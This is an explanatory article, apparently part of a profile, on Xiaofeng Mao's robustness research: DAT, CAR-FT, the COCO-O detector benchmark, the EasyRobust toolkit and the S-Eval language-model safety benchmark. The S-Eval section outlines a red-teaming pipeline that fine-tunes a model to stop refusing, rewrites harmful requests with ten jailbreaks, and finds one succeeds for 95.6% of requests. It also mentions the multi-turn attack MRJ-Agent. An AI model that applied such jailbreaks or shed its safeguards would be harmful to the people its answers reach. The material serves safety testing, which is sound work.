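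The best-known result comes from ViT-Huge, a very large transformer pretrained with MAE, a method that teaches a model to fill in hidden parts of pictures. Its mCE was 31.40 when fine-tuned with DAT and 33.92 without it. On Stylized-ImageNet, where objects keep their shapes but have misleading textures, its accuracy was 32.77% with DAT and 26.36% without. Most of this performance came from the underlying model. DAT had a greater effect on a smaller transformer, ViT-B/16, lowering its mCE from 54.50 to 44.65 and raising its clean accuracy from 79.91% to 81.46%.

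The adversarial step seems to matter less than one might expect from the method's name. In tests on ResNet-50, the researchers also trained on unperturbed VQGAN reconstructions and on images with 3.8% of the visual words randomly swapped.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | FGSM | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.13 | 12.19 | 76.70 |
| Reconstructions only | 76.38 | 23.94 | 76.31 |
| Random word changes | 76.47 | 29.01 | 74.71 |
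| DAT | 76.52 | 30.66 | 74.16 |

Random changes produced about nine tenths of DAT's gain under FGSM and more than three quarters of its gain in mCE. Choosing the words adversarially adds a small but consistent improvement. This may add more in transformers, which benefited more from DAT overall, but the comparison covers only ResNet-50.

DAT was also not always the best option. On ResNet-50, a method that trains on pictures with altered textures had an mCE of 67.55. On ViT-B/16, Pyramid AT came close to DAT in mCE (44.95) and had slightly higher clean accuracy. The researchers used AutoAttack only with changes of up to 1/255, so the evidence for adversarial robustness is as limited as it is for RVT.

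*Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (2021), whose first author is a different researcher, Chengzhi Mao, had already used visual words. Its model takes the words as part of its input even after training. The model's mCE of 46.22 is slightly worse than the 44.65 of ViT-B/16 with DAT.

DAT depends on accurate reconstructions. With a less accurate converter from the image generator DALL-E, ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell to 75.23%. Converters have improved since then, and *VQ-Transplant* (2026) describes recent VQGAN-based methods as the state of the art in reconstruction, though training them takes substantial resources. Better converters may help DAT only modestly, since reducing the codebook from 16,384 words to 256 left clean accuracy unchanged.

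### Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning

By late 2022, instead of training image models from scratch, many developers fine-tuned a large existing model such as CLIP, which means they trained it further for their own task. CLIP learned from pictures paired with written descriptions. It can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with sentences such as "a sketch of a dog" and choosing the closest match.

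Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises its accuracy there from 68.3% to 81.2% but lowers its average accuracy on five test sets with distribution shift from 53.5% to 48.7%. In *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2022; published in the International Journal of Computer Vision in 2024), Mao, Chen and colleagues attributed this drop to the loss of what CLIP had learned about context. The descriptions used to train CLIP cover style, background and viewpoint as well as the object, while ImageNet labels name only the object.

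They tested this by having CLIP classify images as art paintings, cartoons, photographs or sketches. Its accuracy was 82.5% before fine-tuning and 26.7% afterwards, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Their remedy, CAR-FT, keeps a frozen copy of the original CLIP during fine-tuning. For each training picture, both versions estimate how well different context descriptions fit, such as "a drawing of" or "a dark photo of". The training then minimises

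L = L_CE + α · KL[ p_original ‖ p_fine-tuned ]

L_CE is the usual classification error. The two p's are the context estimates, as probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when they are equal and grows as they differ more. The weight α is 1. Nobody has to label the contexts, because the original CLIP supplies the estimates.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets | ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and similar) |
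|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 68.3 | 53.5 | 77.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.2 | 48.7 | 65.0 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 58.1 | 78.8 |
| CAR-FT | 83.3 | 56.9 | 75.4 |
| CAR-FT with WiSE-FT | 82.1 | 58.9 | 79.2 |

CAR-FT recovered the ability to recognise contexts, scoring 83.5% on the four-way test, and improved accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images. WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, did better than CAR-FT under distribution shift but worse on ImageNet when used with its best mixing ratio. Combining the two gave the highest robustness, but ImageNet accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with CAR-FT alone.

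On DomainBed, a collection of tests in which a model is trained on some kinds of images and tested on another, CAR-FT averaged 78.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same CLIP model reached 72.2%, and the best earlier result, with a different model, was 77.3%. For three of the five datasets, the context descriptions named the kinds of images, apparently including the one held back for testing. That gave CAR-FT a hint it would not have with unfamiliar kinds of images. The hint cannot explain all of the improvement, because the largest gain over ordinary fine-tuning, from 52.3% to 61.9%, came on a dataset with only generic descriptions.

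The method works only for models that connect images with text, and only if the original model is good. It improved robustness by no more than 0.3 points in two weaker CLIP-like models trained on 15 million image-text pairs.

Like CAR-FT, *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes existing models to make them more robust, because fully retraining a large modern model would take too much computation. It tries to stop vision transformers from relying on misleading cues by changing which parts of a picture influence their answers. Four of its five robustness tests were also used for CAR-FT.

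## Measuring robustness, and Mao's recent work

Mao's defences were mostly for classifiers. Many practical systems instead use object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. In 2023 researchers had few good ways to test detectors under distribution shift. The existing tests used artificially damaged pictures, road scenes, or 20 or fewer kinds of object.

### COCO-O

*COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), presented at ICCV, a leading computer vision conference, introduced a broader test. COCO, the standard dataset for detectors, covers 80 everyday categories, such as dogs, cars and bowls. COCO-O (the final O stands for "out-of-distribution") keeps the categories but shows the objects in forms that are rare in ordinary photographs.

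The researchers collected the images by typing combinations such as "cartoon + dog" into search engines. Most results showed a single object in the centre, which is easy to locate, so they added searches such as "cartoon + dog + car". They also controlled the number of images per search to keep the categories balanced. The finished set has 6,782 images and 26,624 labelled boxes.

Researchers usually compare detectors by mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that depends on how accurately a detector finds objects, names them and places boxes around them. The table shows the results for Faster R-CNN, a widely used older detector.

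| Kind of image | Number of images | mAP of Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Weather (rain, snow, fog) | 961 | 25.1 |
| Painting | 954 | 23.3 |
| Handmade objects (origami, toys, sculptures) | 961 | 16.3 |
| Cartoon | 1,996 | 13.9 |
| Tattoo | 918 | 10.1 |
| Sketch | 992 | 9.8 |

The average is 16.4, compared with 37.4 on ordinary COCO images, a drop of about 56%. Sketches and tattoos are hardest, probably because they lack most of the colour and texture of real objects.

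Detectors that do well on COCO tend to do well on COCO-O too, so a high COCO-O score may only reflect a better detector overall. To separate the two, the researchers calculated effective robustness:

ER = (mAP on COCO-O) − 0.45 × (mAP on COCO)

The factor 0.45 comes from a line fitted to 11 classic detectors. Faster R-CNN has an ER of about −0.4, so it does roughly as well on COCO-O as its COCO score predicts.

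Mao and colleagues tested more than 100 detectors and also varied the detectors' individual parts. A classic detector has a backbone, which extracts features from the image; a neck, which combines features at different scales; and a head, which places boxes around objects and labels them.

| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | ER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.41 |
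| The same with a PVTv2-B2 backbone | 45.6 | 24.9 | +4.33 |
| The same with a NAS-FPN neck | 38.0 | 15.1 | −2.00 |
| The same with the best alternative head | 40.0 | 18.6 | +0.62 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 17.1 | −1.82 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 18.5 | −1.49 |

The backbone mattered most. Using PVTv2-B2, a vision transformer, as the backbone brought a similar gain in a second detector, RetinaNet. DETR and Deformable DETR instead use transformers to predict boxes directly, without hand-designed rules about likely positions, and both did worse than expected from their COCO scores. The researchers suspected that what these detectors learn about locating objects depends too heavily on the training data, but they did not establish the cause. Mao had co-written a 2022 paper on another detector of this family, D²ETR.

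Training choices had smaller effects. Removing MixUp, which blends training images, lowered the YOLOX-S detector's COCO-O score from 19.8 to 17.7. Pre-training the backbone on a larger version of ImageNet raised Faster R-CNN's ER to +1.20. Longer training did not consistently improve robustness, which suggests that some of its gains on COCO come from overfitting to that test.

A defence against adversarial examples did not help with distribution shift. RobustDet, an adversarially trained detector, scored 13.7 on COCO-O, compared with 18.7 for the same detector without the defence. Its COCO score also fell, from 42.0 to 31.0, while its ER hardly changed, so the drop on COCO-O came mainly from lower overall accuracy. Det-AdvProp, which uses adversarial examples mainly to improve ordinary accuracy, raised another detector's COCO-O score from 22.0 to 22.9.

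The largest gains came from very large models trained on additional data. The best, EVA, scored 64.2 on COCO and 57.8 on COCO-O. ViTDet-H, which had the highest ER among detectors trained only on standard data, scored 58.7 and 34.3.

Mao and colleagues warned that the large models may have seen cartoons, sketches and similar images during training. A high COCO-O score for one of these models could therefore reflect familiarity with such images rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar ones. The scores also don't fully isolate the effect of style, since snow hides parts of objects and tattoos bend with the body. Some labels are debatable, such as "person" for the cartoon characters of "The Powerpuff Girls".

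COCO-O is also small by later standards. *COUNTS*, a newer benchmark for detectors and for language models that process images, has more than 222,000 samples and covers 14 natural shifts.

### EasyRobust

The COCO-O dataset is distributed through EasyRobust, the toolkit that Mao and co-authors described in a March 2025 paper. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the toolkit's repository to 22 February 2022, about three years before the paper.

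EasyRobust has three main uses:

- **Training.** It includes scripts for adversarial training, the Robust Vision Transformer, Discrete Adversarial Training and many methods from other groups. It also covers robust fine-tuning of CLIP.
- **Testing.** A few lines of code run a model through AutoAttack and up to seven test sets with distribution shift, including ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.
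- **Analysis.** Its tools show which parts of an image a model attends to, where the boundaries between its classes lie, and whether it relies more on shape or texture.

Earlier toolkits tended to be narrower. Foolbox mainly generates adversarial examples, and MIT's robustness library concentrates on adversarial training. EasyRobust covers adversarial examples and distribution shift, and includes more than 30 trained models.

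The documentation uses an ordinary ResNet-50 to show why one test is not enough. The model scores 76.1% on the standard ImageNet test, but 36.2% on ImageNet-R, 24.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, 7.4% on Stylized-ImageNet and 0.0% under AutoAttack.

In September 2022 the team released 16 adversarially trained models. The table compares some of EasyRobust's models with one from the MIT library under AutoAttack with ε = 4.

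| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 75.05 | 47.42 |
| Swin-S | 73.41 | 46.76 |
| ViT-B/16 | 70.64 | 43.04 |
| ResNet-101 | 69.51 | 41.04 |
| ResNet-50 | 65.1 | 34.9 |
| ResNet-50 from the MIT library | 64.02 | 34.96 |

The two ResNet-50 models are almost equally robust, which suggests that EasyRobust's training script works as intended. EasyRobust's advantage in the table comes from newer architectures.

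The Swin results are more surprising because Swin-S beats the larger ViT-B/16 by almost four points, even though it uses local-window attention, which the Robust Vision Transformer study reported as harmful to robustness. That study did not use adversarially trained models, so its architectural advice may not apply to them. Swin and ViT also differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of local-window attention.

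The *EasyRobust* toolkit has a modest following on GitHub, where users bookmark projects they like with stars. It had 314 stars in a July 2024 record, 332 stars and 38 forks (copies made by other users) on Ecosyste.ms in 2025, and 338 stars by April 2026 on OpenTrain AI's page for the Robust Vision Transformer paper by Mao and colleagues.

EasyRobust no longer seems to be maintained. Its last recorded code change was on 30 June 2024, almost nine months before the paper appeared. OpenTrain AI still recommended it as the best-maintained implementation of the Robust Vision Transformer, but anyone using it with current software will probably have to fix some of the code.

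*A Comprehensive Toolkit for Generalized Robust Vision*, a five-page paper, followed at CIKM 2025, a conference on information and knowledge management. Zhao Li, Chen, Xue and Mao wrote it, according to dblp's list of Xue's publications, *Hui Xue 0001*. It is probably a short version of the March paper, which has a similar title and which all four also co-wrote.

### Testing the safety of language models

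Mao's clearest move beyond vision is a paper on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *S-Eval* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) automated the search for prompts that lead these models to give harmful answers. Zhejiang University and Alibaba collaborated on the work, which appeared in a software engineering journal in 2025. Mao is the fifth of twelve authors on the journal version.

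Test sets of this kind had mostly required a lot of manual work and soon became outdated as models improved. S-Eval uses one language model to write the tests and another to judge the answers:

1. The researchers defined 102 risks in eight areas, including crime, data privacy and extremism.
2. They fine-tuned Qwen-14B-Chat, an Alibaba model, to write harmful requests for each risk. This meant deliberately removing its tendency to refuse.
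3. The system discarded near-duplicates and requests that several other models almost always handled safely.
4. The same model rewrote each remaining request using ten known jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get past a model's safeguards.
5. A second fine-tuned Qwen model labelled each answer as safe or unsafe and explained why.

This produced 20,000 basic requests, half in Chinese and half in English, and 200,000 jailbreak versions. When asked to write requests about crime, the model fine-tuned to write the tests produced a usable one in 82.8% of attempts, compared with only 12.3% for GPT-4, which refused 80% of the time.

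The judging model agreed with human labels more often than the alternatives did. Its balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe answers equal weight, was 92.2% in Chinese and 88.2% in English, compared with 78.0% and 72.4% for GPT-4-Turbo. However, all 2,000 answers in this comparison came from one model, Qwen-7B-Chat. The judging model had been trained partly on answers from Qwen models, so it may be less accurate on answers from other models.

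The researchers then tested 21 language models on a sample of 2,000 basic requests and their jailbreak versions. The safety score is the percentage of basic requests that a model answers safely. In English, scores ranged from 34.2 for Mistral-7B-Instruct to 87.6 for Baidu's ErnieBot-4.0. GPT-4o scored 52.0, compared with 98.9 on AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests.

S-Eval's wide range of scores makes it more useful for comparing models than AdvBench, on which most models scored above 95. S-Eval's low scores alone do not make it a better test, because many of the easy requests had been filtered out.

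Safety scores also varied with language. Baichuan2-13B-Chat scored 77.4 in English but 33.9 in Korean. ChatGLM3-6B had its highest score in Korean, but only because it often gave irrelevant or repetitive answers, so a high safety score can reflect a model's inability to answer properly.

The jailbreak results resemble those of Mao's work on combining image attacks. In English, the average jailbreak succeeded 43.6% of the time, only about five percentage points more than the same requests without a jailbreak. But at least one of the ten jailbreaks worked for 95.6% of requests. Yuan and colleagues concluded that models are vulnerable to an attacker who can try several methods. The true figure may be somewhat lower than 95.6%, because the judging model could misclassify a safe answer as harmful in any of the ten attempts.

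In each of the three model families that the researchers compared by size, safety improved with size but then declined in the largest version. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to systems in use in 2026. The method is less dated because users can add new risks and jailbreaks. An unnamed industrial partner used S-Eval to check several models that serve millions of people. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) considers S-Eval particularly suitable for companies that need to monitor many versions of a model.

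Mao's colleagues have moved much further into language-model safety than Mao has. For 2024 and 2025, dblp lists Xue, Chen, Duan and Li on various papers about jailbreaks and safeguards for language models. They include MRJ-Agent, which spreads an attack over several rounds of conversation, and Kelp, which looks for signs of risk while a model is still writing its answer. Mao is listed on only one of these papers, S-Eval.

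### Present role and stated aims

S-Eval and the March 2025 EasyRobust paper both list Mao's affiliation as Alibaba Group, without a department or job title. Mao may still work at Alibaba, but no later paper was found to confirm this.

EasyRobust's documentation links to a Chinese article about the Robust Vision Transformer whose headline credits the model to Alibaba Security. This suggests that Mao's team belonged to that department in 2022, though the headline doesn't include any researchers' names.

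Mao's stated views come from papers written with others. *EasyRobust* states the broadest aim. It notes that machine vision is less robust than human perception and aims to help close the gap.

The COCO-O paper is more specific, urging developers to test new detectors under distribution shift. It also argues that researchers should look for better algorithms instead of relying only on larger training sets, because success with familiar kinds of images may not carry over to new ones. This argument goes somewhat against the paper's own results, in which the models with the most training data did best.

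S-Eval calls for rigorous safety tests before companies release language models. Because the paper has twelve authors, it is weak evidence of Mao's personal opinions. None of these papers sets out Mao's position on AI risk or governance.
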